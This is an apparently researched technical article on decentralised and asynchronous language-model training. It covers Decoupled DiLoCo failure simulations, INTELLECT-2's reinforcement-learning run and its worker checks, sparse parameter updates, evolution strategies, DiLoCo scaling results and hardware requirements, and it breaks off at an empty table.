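Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, generating random failures by assuming that each chip fails once a year. They then trained models on roughly a thousand real chips, removing workers or shrinking batches whenever the simulated cluster lost hardware.

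The simulator also gives the goodput, the share of allocated chip time spent on useful training steps. "Elastic" data parallelism can drop a broken group of chips and continue with the rest, but the whole run has to pause for each change.

| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
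| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement, compares the 88 per cent with 27 per cent, the figure for data parallelism without elasticity. The 58 per cent for data parallelism with elasticity is the fairer comparison, because Google already has elastic training. Both comparisons depend on the assumed failure rate, which the researchers chose arbitrarily and call aggressive.

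The failures did little harm to the models. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on one trillion tokens under the 1.2-million-chip schedule averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism under the same schedule. Results were more mixed after further training to follow instructions. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.3 on a knowledge test and 28.7 on school maths, while a data-parallel model trained without failures scored 21.4 and 23.8.

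The next table compares three model sizes without failures, again with 8 workers.

| Parameters | Tokens | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data parallelism | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

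The text scores are practically equal, but Decoupled DiLoCo scores slightly lower on images at every size. Short training may explain the gap. When the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher on both text (64.9 against 64.5) and images (52.1 against 50.6).

### Mixed chips and distant sites

Another experiment combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, with four workers on each. The slowest worker was 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random differences in speed. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters in three ways:

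| Syncer waits for | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| One worker, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One worker, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the syncer usually merged a fragment from just one worker at a time, and the model's quality fell sharply. A short wait restored the quality without leaving any chips idle.

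Workers can also join for part of a run, for instance at night when other users need fewer chips. In one test, Douillard, Rush and colleagues temporarily raised the number of workers from 4 to 8 while keeping the total compute fixed. The extra workers cut training time by 25 per cent with Decoupled DiLoCo but increased it by 2 per cent with data parallelism, because moving the model to them and exchanging gradients with them took more time than they saved.

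In the clearest real-world test of training over long distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with 8 workers in four regions of the United States. According to Douillard, the connections between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing links between data centres can often provide. Training ran about as fast as with all the workers in one data centre, because each transfer finished within a single training step.

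Douillard also reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distance, but the technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve much more bandwidth in advance. The quality comparisons come from the smaller models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

All of these sites belonged to Google, and the syncer ran on stable, trusted machines. Even the lower figure of 2 Gbps is 33 times the upload speed of the home internet connection in Epoch AI's example.

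## Workers that send back only results

In the methods described so far, workers exchange parameters or gradients. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model after its main training, most workers send much less. They use the current model to attempt tasks and send back the text of their attempts, which a smaller group of machines uses to update the model.

### Learning from attempts

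A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It suits tasks that a program can grade, such as maths problems with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. The model writes a group of answers to each task, and the program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

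Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Workers can generate answers without communicating with one another, and they need less memory than the machines that update the model, because they don't store gradients or optimiser states. Epoch AI points out that generating answers takes more GPU-hours than updating the model, because memory speed limits generation, even though updating takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. Developers also discard groups in which every answer got the same reward, so workers generate many answers that are never used for an update.

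### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

The best-documented example is a run by Prime Intellect, which Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it for about two weeks with hardware that anyone could contribute. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part. One cycle worked like this:

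1. A central training cluster published the latest parameters, which took up 62 GB. Relay servers needed 14 minutes on average to deliver them to the workers, at about 590 Mbps.
2. The workers generated answers to problems from a set of 285,000 maths and programming tasks, and scored them.
3. They uploaded the answers, and validators checked a sample.
4. The cluster collected 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and used them for eight optimiser steps.

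Workers downloaded far more data than they sent back. At 4 bytes per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB. Even if all 4,096 answers were that long, they would total only about 160 MB, while every worker had to download 62 GB. This suits home connections, which usually download faster than they upload.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that the scattered workers used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster.

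### Training on answers from an old model

In the run with shorter answers, delivering the parameters took 14 minutes, collecting enough checked answers took another 22 minutes, and updating the model took 22 minutes. If each stage had waited for the one before, a cycle would have taken 58 minutes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the stages overlap. Workers keep generating answers with an older model while the new parameters are on their way, and the cluster trains on answers that have already arrived. A cycle therefore took about 22 minutes, and the training GPUs were hardly ever idle.

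The drawback is that workers generate answers with stale parameters. An answer has an off-policy delay of τ steps if its worker used the parameters from τ updates ago. INTELLECT-2 used a delay of two steps, and Epoch AI gives two to five as the usual range.

Stale answers reflect what an older model tended to write. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by a ratio, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 1 per cent and the current one gives it 50 per cent, so the ratio is 50. The usual rule limits large ratios for tokens in good answers but not for tokens in bad ones, so this one token could count 50 times as much as an ordinary token and distort the whole update. Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4 in such cases, after spikes of this kind had made their models collapse.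 (They took the old probabilities from the cluster's own model just before updating it, so their ratio did not measure the workers' staleness.)

Researchers disagree about how much staleness is safe. Jaghouar and colleagues found that delays of up to four steps did no harm in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence about larger models, because the test used texts of only 2,048 tokens, and in Prime Intellect's other experiments the 32-billion-parameter models became unstable while smaller ones did not. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that delays of several steps compromise quality, and the system it describes allows a delay of only one step.

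### Checking strangers' work

A dishonest worker could save effort by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. Prime Intellect had a check for each:

- Workers recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished answer through the real model and compared the values. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once.
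- Validators also looked at how probable the chosen tokens were. This could expose a worker that wrote with a small model and used the large one only to make the fingerprints.
- An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability of more than 10 per cent.
- A formula based on the worker's address and the step number determined which problems it had to attempt.

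Workers did not know which answers the validators would check, and the network penalised and expelled any worker that failed a check. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1 per cent. But Prime Intellect ran the training cluster, the validators and the relay servers itself, so outsiders only generated answers.

The gains in test scores were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
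|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is less than one problem. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it makes the run better evidence that the logistics work than that the method produces a much better model. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect went back to a centralised setting to train INTELLECT-3, the larger successor.

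### Sending only the parameters that changed

Sending the parameters to workers is the slowest part of the communication. In 2026, several groups found a way to send about a hundredth as much data without losing any information. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) observed in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99 per cent of a model's parameters look the same before and after an update.

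Because of rounding, few of the parameters that workers use change at each update. The trainer stores parameters in 32 bits, but workers run the model in a 16-bit format, in which a stored value changes only after the parameter has moved by about 1/256 of its size. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. Reinforcement learning typically uses steps of around 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit value. The trainer therefore sends only the values that have changed and their positions, and the worker ends up with exactly the model it would have downloaded in full. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts each delivery from 14 GB to 140 MB.

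The saving depends on those small steps. According to Ruan and colleagues, pre-training uses learning rates about a hundred times higher, so the method can't be expected to work as well there.

Ruan and colleagues used the same idea to train models with 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions of the world. Sending a full 8-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps connection takes 128 seconds, longer than the 45 seconds that workers need to generate their answers. The updates sent instead were 79 times smaller than the full model, and training ran within 9 per cent of the speed of an ideal single data centre. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates about 60 to 101 times smaller for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. With a 60-fold reduction, an update to a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would shrink from 1,342 GB to about 22 GB, which would still take 50 minutes to send at 60 Mbps.

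The machines that update the model can also be in different places. Miahi and Belilovsky had several trainers each take eight steps alone, then merge their work as in DiLoCo. The trainers sent only changes large enough not to be lost in the rounding and saved the rest for later. On maths problems, the results matched those of ordinary DiLoCo for all four models tested. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each trainer's message shrank from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB.

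### Fourteen Macs and a trillion parameters

Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a 2026 run that trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers. The workers, fourteen ordinary Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto, generated the answers, and a single NVIDIA B200, a data-centre chip, updated the model. The share of new questions that the model answered correctly on the first try rose from 29 to 63 per cent.

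The Macs and the trainer exchanged everything through an online storage service, with no direct connections between them or among the Macs. The trainer published a new version of the model there about every ten minutes. Each update was about 90 MB instead of 9 GB, small enough to download in seven seconds at 100 Mbps. A Mac that joined late downloaded a recent full copy and the updates since then. One was ready to work in 124 seconds.

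Miahi deliberately ran the Macs below their top speed. The trainer accepted only answers that were at most three model versions old. A Mac generated the most tokens per second with 128 answers in progress at once, but a batch then took 978 seconds, and the trainer had updated the model by the time it finished. With 64 answers in progress, a batch took 486 seconds and the Mac also finished more answers per hour.

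Fourteen Macs were enough to keep the B200 fully occupied, so a larger fleet would have needed more training hardware. Other groups are trying to recruit contributors openly. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, for example, offers them incentives and publishes the training metrics live.

By far the largest example comes from a single company. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2 model across three GPU regions because no single region had room for the whole job. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as INTELLECT-2.

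### Evolution strategies

GRPO still needs machines that compute gradients. Evolution strategies do without them. Each worker adds a small random change to the parameters, tries the changed model on some tasks and reports one number, the score. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, update the model by

M ← M + (α / N) × (E₁f₁ + E₂f₂ + … + E_N f_N)

where M is the current parameters, α the learning rate and N the number of trials. E_i is the random change in trial i, and f_i is the score of the model with parameters M + σE_i, where σ sets the size of the changes. Changes that scored well therefore get more weight.

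Workers don't need to send the random changes. A computer generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and any computer with the same seed can generate the same numbers. Each worker has the others' seeds from the beginning, so once they have exchanged scores, each can rebuild all the changes and make the same update. A million scores at 4 bytes each come to 4 MB, however large the model is.

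Take a model with two parameters, both equal to 1, whose score is three times the first minus the second. With σ = 0.1, four trials might look like this:

| Change E | Parameters tried | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 2.2 |
| (+1, −1) | (1.1, 0.9) | 2.4 |
| (−1, +1) | (0.9, 1.1) | 1.6 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 |

Multiplying each change by its score and averaging gives (0.3, −0.1). Dividing by σ gives (3, −1), which is exactly the gradient of the score.

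This works out neatly because the four changes balance. With random changes and many parameters, most of the estimate is noise. If the score is linear in d parameters and the workers subtract the average score, the error after N trials is about √(d/N) times as long as the gradient. For a billion parameters and a million trials, that is about 32 times. Small steps can still improve the model, because the errors of successive updates partly cancel while the useful part adds up. But the method needs many trials to make good progress.

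Trials used to take a lot of computing power because each one needed its own full set of changed parameters. Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, a more efficient method that builds the change to each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a trial then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the chip can share most of its computation between trials. This made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster.

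They tested it mainly on RWKV-7, a family of open language models:

- A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 per cent on number puzzles, compared with 23 per cent for GRPO with the same GPU and training time.
- A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13 to 30 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7 to 33 per cent on AIME 2025 after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. There is no comparison with GRPO, which needed too much memory.

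EGGROLL works well with RWKV-7 because the model's design leaves memory free for many trials at once. In the number-puzzle test, a GPU could generate 1,024 answers in parallel with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods did about equally well.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of trials per random change. EGGROLL tests each change twice, adding it once and subtracting it once. Their version tests each change once and compares the score with those of the other trials. With the same training time, their version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, using models of up to 14 billion parameters, and was never significantly worse.

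These results support the algorithm, but they don't test it on scattered machines. Every worker also has to rebuild the update, and adding up N of the simplest EGGROLL changes takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on N tokens. With a million trials spread over thousands of workers, each might do more arithmetic to rebuild the update than to run its own trials.

### What the workers need to start with

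All these methods have to keep every worker's model up to date. Small patches or shared seeds let workers already taking part do this with little communication, but a new worker still has to download the whole model.

These workers also need a model that can already solve some of the problems, because it learns nothing from failed attempts alone. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 625 groups of 16 answers will contain a success. Jaghouar and colleagues saw this effect in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its rewards barely rose until they removed the problems that were too easy or too hard, keeping only those it solved in one to four of eight tries.

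Evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, but Sarkar and colleagues did so only with a tiny one that predicts single characters. With 1,048,576 trials per update, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a small transformer trained with gradients on equally large batches of text, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

For now, scattered workers can do much of the later training but depend on someone else for the pre-training. That could still matter for policy if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of development, depending partly on whether compute thresholds count it. Transformer suggests that a shift towards reinforcement learning could encourage companies to spread out their training without the large sites or new fibre that make it easy to monitor today. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI cautions in the same piece that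 the effects of the shift are highly uncertain.

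## How quality changes with more workers and larger models

A group that wanted to match a large data centre would need many workers and a large model. Whether DiLoCo could work for such a group depends on how much it reduces model quality as the number of workers and the size of the model grow.

### The scaling study

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough measurements. The team worked at Google and included Arthur Douillard, lead author of the original DiLoCo paper. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on web text, always with 20 tokens per parameter. They compared data parallelism with DiLoCo using 1, 2, 4 and 8 workers that synchronised every 30 steps (H = 30). For each combination, they searched for the best learning rates and batch size and kept the result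 with the lowest loss.

The total amount of training text was the same for any number of workers. At each step the workers divided one global batch equally, so with eight workers, each processed an eighth of it. The results therefore show how splitting the work affects model quality at equal compute.

Charles and colleagues then used the small models to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and trained these larger models using up to four workers. The table gives each model's loss.

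| Parameters | Tokens | Data parallelism | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.7 billion | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 90 million | 1.8 billion | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 180 million | 3.6 billion | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 335 million | 6.6 billion | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 550 million | 11 billion | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
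| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
| 2.4 billion | 48 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not run |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not run |

Loss almost always rose with the number of workers, but the gap between DiLoCo and data parallelism narrowed as the models grew. With eight workers, the gap fell from 3.9 per cent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 per cent at 2.4 billion. With two workers, DiLoCo's loss fell below that of data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and stayed slightly lower in the two larger models.

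Charles and colleagues fitted the formula L(N) = A × N^(−α) to each column, using the models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. A larger α means the loss falls faster as the model grows. The last column below comes from setting each DiLoCo formula equal to the data-parallelism formula.

| Method | A | α | Model size at which DiLoCo draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 18.129 | 0.0953 | |
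| DiLoCo, 1 worker | 18.363 | 0.0961 | about 9 million |
| DiLoCo, 2 workers | 18.768 | 0.0969 | about 2.5 billion |
| DiLoCo, 4 workers | 19.762 | 0.0992 | about 4 billion |
| DiLoCo, 8 workers | 21.051 | 0.1018 | about 10 billion |

The runs with four workers do not support the prediction from these curves that DiLoCo would beat data parallelism with any of these numbers of workers once the model was large enough. By the formulas, DiLoCo's loss at 10 billion parameters should have been 0.35 per cent lower than data parallelism's, but it was 0.29 per cent higher. The gap was 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.27 per cent at 4 billion, so it had stopped shrinking. (The paper prints 0.18 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match its own loss figures.) Charles and colleagues did not tune the two largest models individually, so better settings might have closed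 the gap.

The crossing points are also sensitive to small errors. At 10 billion parameters, the formulas predict a loss of 2.02 for data parallelism, 3 per cent below the real figure. The gap between the methods is a tenth the size of this error. A formula of this kind also falls towards zero as N grows, although the loss on real text cannot fall below a certain level above zero.

Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula for DiLoCo with any number of workers M:

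L(N, M) = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Under this formula, each doubling of the number of workers raises the loss by 0.8 per cent, whatever the size of the model. That can't be quite right if adding workers harms larger models less. A formula in which the number of workers, M, changes the exponent of the model size, N, L = A × N^(α + βM) + C, predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter results better, with an average error of 0.25 per cent compared with 0.44 per cent for the first formula. The paper leaves the correct form as an open problem.

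### Why one worker beats data parallelism

DiLoCo with one worker had a lower loss than data parallelism at every model size. The one worker is the entire cluster, whose chips still average their gradients at every step, so this version saves no communication. It differs from data parallelism only in taking an outer step with Nesterov momentum after every 30 inner steps. Charles and colleagues attribute the lower loss to this infrequent momentum, and describe the method as an enhanced version of Lookahead, an older optimiser that also alternates between fast inner steps and a slow outer one.

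The loss improves by 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. At 2.4 billion parameters, data parallelism would need roughly 8 per cent more compute to match it. Horoi and colleagues independently found the same effect, with losses of 2.869 against 2.881 at 178 million parameters and 2.630 against 2.633 at 512 million.

This gain depends on how the settings were chosen, though. Charles and colleagues predicted settings for their largest models in two ways, using either a separate formula for each number of workers or a joint formula, which is the one used in the table above. With the separate formula, the one-worker model with 10 billion parameters had a loss of 2.103, which is worse than data parallelism. The choice of settings affected the loss four times as much as the choice of training method.

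A comparison between data parallelism and DiLoCo with several workers therefore mixes the benefit of the outer optimiser with the harm from splitting the work. Comparing DiLoCo with several workers to DiLoCo with one isolates the effect of splitting. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight workers do 1.5 per cent worse than one worker and 1.1 per cent worse than data parallelism. The two-worker runs that beat data parallelism did not beat DiLoCo with one worker, except with the separately predicted settings.

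### Why more workers cost quality

A group training on a fixed amount of text can add workers while keeping the global batch the same, so that each worker gets a smaller share. Alternatively, it can keep each worker's batch the same, so that the global batch grows and the run has fewer steps.

In the first case, each worker processes less text between synchronisations. With a global batch of 524,000 tokens and H = 30, each worker processes about 2 million tokens per round when there are 8 workers, and about 123,000 when there are 128. Each worker's gradients are therefore noisier, and the workers' models drift further apart.

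The second way runs into the critical batch size, which *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) defines broadly as the largest batch at which doubling the batch still almost halves the number of steps. Beyond it, returns diminish. A common approximation for the number of steps needed to reach a given loss is

S = S_min × (1 + B_c / B)

where B is the batch size, B_c the critical batch size and S_min the number of steps that would be needed with an enormous batch. At a quarter of the critical size, training takes 5 × S_min steps. At the critical size it takes 2 × S_min, and at four times the critical size 1.25 × S_min. The last fourfold increase in the batch therefore saves only three-eighths of the steps and uses two and a half times as much text. If the amount of text is fixed, the run ends before it reaches the same loss.

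Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tried both ways in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with H = 100. They work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training. The table gives perplexities.

| Workers | Global batch | Data parallelism | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 million tokens | 17.53 | 18.65 |
| 16 | 0.5 million tokens | 17.22 | 19.99 |
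| 16 | 1 million tokens | 18.17 | 20.91 |

Going from 8 to 16 workers made DiLoCo worse, whether the global batch stayed the same or doubled. Data parallelism also got worse when the batch doubled, as expected near or beyond the critical batch size, although a higher learning rate might have helped. Data parallelism does the same calculation with 8 workers as with 16 if the global batch is the same, yet its results in the first two rows differ by 0.31, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures.

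DiLoCo works better with large batches than data parallelism. In Charles and colleagues' experiments, doubling or quadrupling the batch made data parallelism's results much worse but hardly changed those of DiLoCo with one worker. According to their fitted formulas for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, DiLoCo's best global batch is 1.7 times the data-parallel one with one worker, 2.5 times with two, 3.3 times with four and 3.5 times with eight. A larger batch allows more chips to work at once and shortens the run.

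The larger batch only partly makes up for adding workers. With eight workers and a global batch 3.5 times as large as data parallelism's, each worker's share is still less than half of the batch data parallelism would use. According to the joint formula, the best global batch grows as M^0.34, where M is the number of workers, so it only about doubles when the number of workers grows eightfold.

### From eight workers to ten thousand

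Epoch AI turns the loss in quality into a loss of compute. It reads Charles and colleagues' results as showing that going from one worker to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. The table for 550 million parameters leads to that figure:

- loss with eight workers ÷ loss with one: 2.698 ÷ 2.645 = 1.020
- extra model size needed to make up for it: 1.020^(1/0.0985) ≈ 1.22
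- extra compute: 1.22² ≈ 1.5

The last line squares the number because the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size. The answer is 2.21 when starting from the row for the smallest model and 1.34 when starting from the row for the model with 2.4 billion parameters.

Epoch AI then supposes that every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8 multiplied by itself 4.43 times, the total is

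1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

so 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as a centralised run for the same quality. Epoch AI itself calls this a naive estimate, and it is an extrapolation to 1,250 times the largest group that Charles and colleagues tested. A starting ratio of 1.34 would give less than 4, and 2.21 would give more than 30.

The assumption that each eightfold increase reduces quality by the same amount is also doubtful. Horoi and colleagues tested much larger groups of workers, again with a fixed amount of text and H = 30. The percentages show how far DiLoCo's loss is above or below data parallelism's.

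| Workers | 178 million parameters | Gap | 512 million parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | −0.4% | 2.630 | −0.1% |
| 2 | 2.882 | 0.0% | 2.639 | +0.2% |
| 4 | 2.911 | +1.0% | 2.653 | +0.8% |
| 8 | 2.950 | +2.4% | 2.675 | +1.6% |
| 16 | 3.005 | +4.3% | 2.706 | +2.8% |
| 32 | 3.077 | +6.8% | 2.767 | +5.1% |
| 64 | 3.195 | +10.9% | 2.863 | +8.7% |
| 128 | 3.355 | +16.5% | not run | |

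Each doubling of the number of workers raised the loss by more than the one before. In the smaller model, going from one worker to two raised the loss by 0.5 per cent, and going from 64 to 128 raised it by 5 per cent. With 64 workers, the 512-million-parameter model was barely better than the 178-million-parameter model with one worker, which used about an eighth of the compute. Epoch AI's rule would put the penalty for 64 workers at a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

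For models this small, the sixfold estimate is probably far too low. But a project with 10,000 workers would presumably train a much larger model, which should lose less quality, and it could use better ways of averaging. One of these, IsoLoCo, cut the loss with 64 workers from 2.863 to 2.716. The first correction would raise the estimate and the other two would lower it, but nobody has measured any of them at that scale, so six is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

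### The disagreement over scale

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. Other researchers stress that it gets worse as workers are added. In their slides on *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues call this "DiLoCo's biggest problem", citing results from Charles and colleagues.

The two sides don't contradict each other on the number of workers. In Horoi and colleagues' table, the gap grows with the number of workers at each model size, and with four or more workers it is smaller in the larger model. Their figures agree closely with Google's, although the two teams used different text and code. With eight workers, Charles and colleagues at Google found gaps of 2.3 per cent at 180 million parameters and 1.7 per cent at 550 million, compared with 2.4 and 1.6 per cent in Horoi and colleagues' table.

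Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing perplexity with loss. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also trained their model on 30 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount, and got a perplexity of 15.52 with DiLoCo and eight workers, against 14.85 with data parallelism. The gap is 4.5 per cent in perplexity but only 1.6 per cent in loss, which is close to the 1.3 per cent that Charles and colleagues found for a model of similar size with more frequent synchronisation.

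Studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate longer intervals between synchronisations. Charles and colleagues varied H, the number of training steps between synchronisations, from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but less in larger models, and they infer that large models can synchronise less often. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite. Raising H from 100 to 1,000 had little effect on a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. In the largest model, trained with eight workers on 10 billion tokens, perplexity rose from 18.65 at H = 100 to 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000.

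Three differences between the experiments could explain this:

- Charles and colleagues searched for the best outer learning rate at each interval and found that it rises with H. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues kept the original DiLoCo value of 0.7 throughout.
- The 160-million-parameter model in the second study trained on a different collection of text from the larger ones, so size was not the only thing that changed.
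- The runs with long intervals were short. Ten billion tokens in batches of half a million make about 19,000 steps, which leaves only 19 synchronisations at H = 1,000. Outer momentum takes around ten rounds to build up.

The last point probably matters most. OpenDiLoCo's larger model also had trouble with long intervals, and it too was trained for fewer steps than the smaller one. Khaled and colleagues' bound for convex problems is consistent with this, because its drift term grows with H but shrinks as the run gets longer. If so, large models may well tolerate intervals of hundreds of steps when the run includes enough rounds. Neither study tested this directly, and Charles and colleagues' longest interval was 300 steps.

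The choice of inner optimiser also affects quality, and Thérien and colleagues consider it an overlooked factor. They replace AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of the different directions in each update, and find that the workers' averaged outer gradient then points in a better direction when there are many workers. *MuLoCo* reports better results than DiLoCo in models from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, and at 15 billion parameters, training with 16 workers nearly matched training with one. Horoi and colleagues combined Muon with their own averaging method and got the lowest losses of any method they tried with 32 or more workers. The penalty for adding workers therefore comes partly from the original recipe, and later recipes have reduced it.

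### What nobody has tested together

The experiments test many workers, large models and long runs separately. The test with 128 workers used a model with 178 million parameters. Charles and colleagues trained their 10-billion-parameter model with at most four workers, and the 15-billion-parameter runs used 16. Google's later Decoupled DiLoCo tests, which roughly matched data parallelism on text, used eight workers and models with up to 9 billion parameters.

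There is somewhat more evidence on long training runs. Charles and colleagues trained some of their smaller models on 4 and 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text, up to 320 tokens per parameter, without retuning any settings. The differences between DiLoCo and data parallelism stayed about the same, but these experiments used at most four workers.

These experiments all used far less compute than a large modern run. The 10-billion-parameter model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a 500th of what Meta used for Llama 3 70B. A test at that scale would be expensive because it requires two runs, one with many workers and one with data parallelism, using the same text and equally careful tuning. A finished model such as Covenant-72B shows that a group can complete a large run over the internet, but without a matching data-parallel run, it doesn't show how much compute the group lost by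 working apart.

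## What hardware each site needs

A site needs enough memory to hold its part of the model and a connection fast enough to exchange updates. When workers synchronise only every few hundred steps, memory is often the harder requirement.

### Memory for a whole model

In DiLoCo and its variants, every worker holds the full model, its gradient and the optimiser's records, which take about 16 bytes per parameter. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, this makes

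72 billion × 16 bytes = 1,152 GB

or roughly 1.2 terabytes. A server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips has about 180 GB per chip, or 1,440 GB in total. The model fits, with less than 300 GB left for the intermediate results of each step. A DiLoCo worker also needs a copy of the parameters from the last synchronisation, which takes another 288 GB at 4 bytes each. It can keep this copy in the server's ordinary memory, which is slower, because it needs the copy only once per round.

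| Parameters | Memory at 16 bytes each | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24 GB | One RTX 4090 gaming card, completely full |
| 10 billion | 160 GB | One B200 |
| 72 billion | 1,152 GB | One server with eight B200s |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek v3) | 10,736 GB | Eight such servers |

Adding workers does not reduce the memory each one needs. Ten thousand owners of gaming cards can't train a 72-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, because none of their machines can hold a replica of the model. The workers don't have to be identical, though, and Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo mixed two generations of chips. For mixture-of-experts models, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) proposes that each site train only some of the experts, so that each site needs less memory.

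### The time for one synchronisation

If a model has P parameters, each message uses b bits per parameter and the connection has bandwidth B, then

time for one transfer = P × b / B

For a 10-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter, each message is 80 billion bits. Suppose each worker is a server with eight H100s and processes half a million tokens per step, which takes about 10 seconds at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed. If workers synchronise every 100 steps (H = 100), each computes for about 1,000 seconds between synchronisations. If a worker stops computing while it communicates, the fraction of time it spends computing is 1,000 / (1,000 + transfer time in seconds).

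| | 100 Mbps | 1 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
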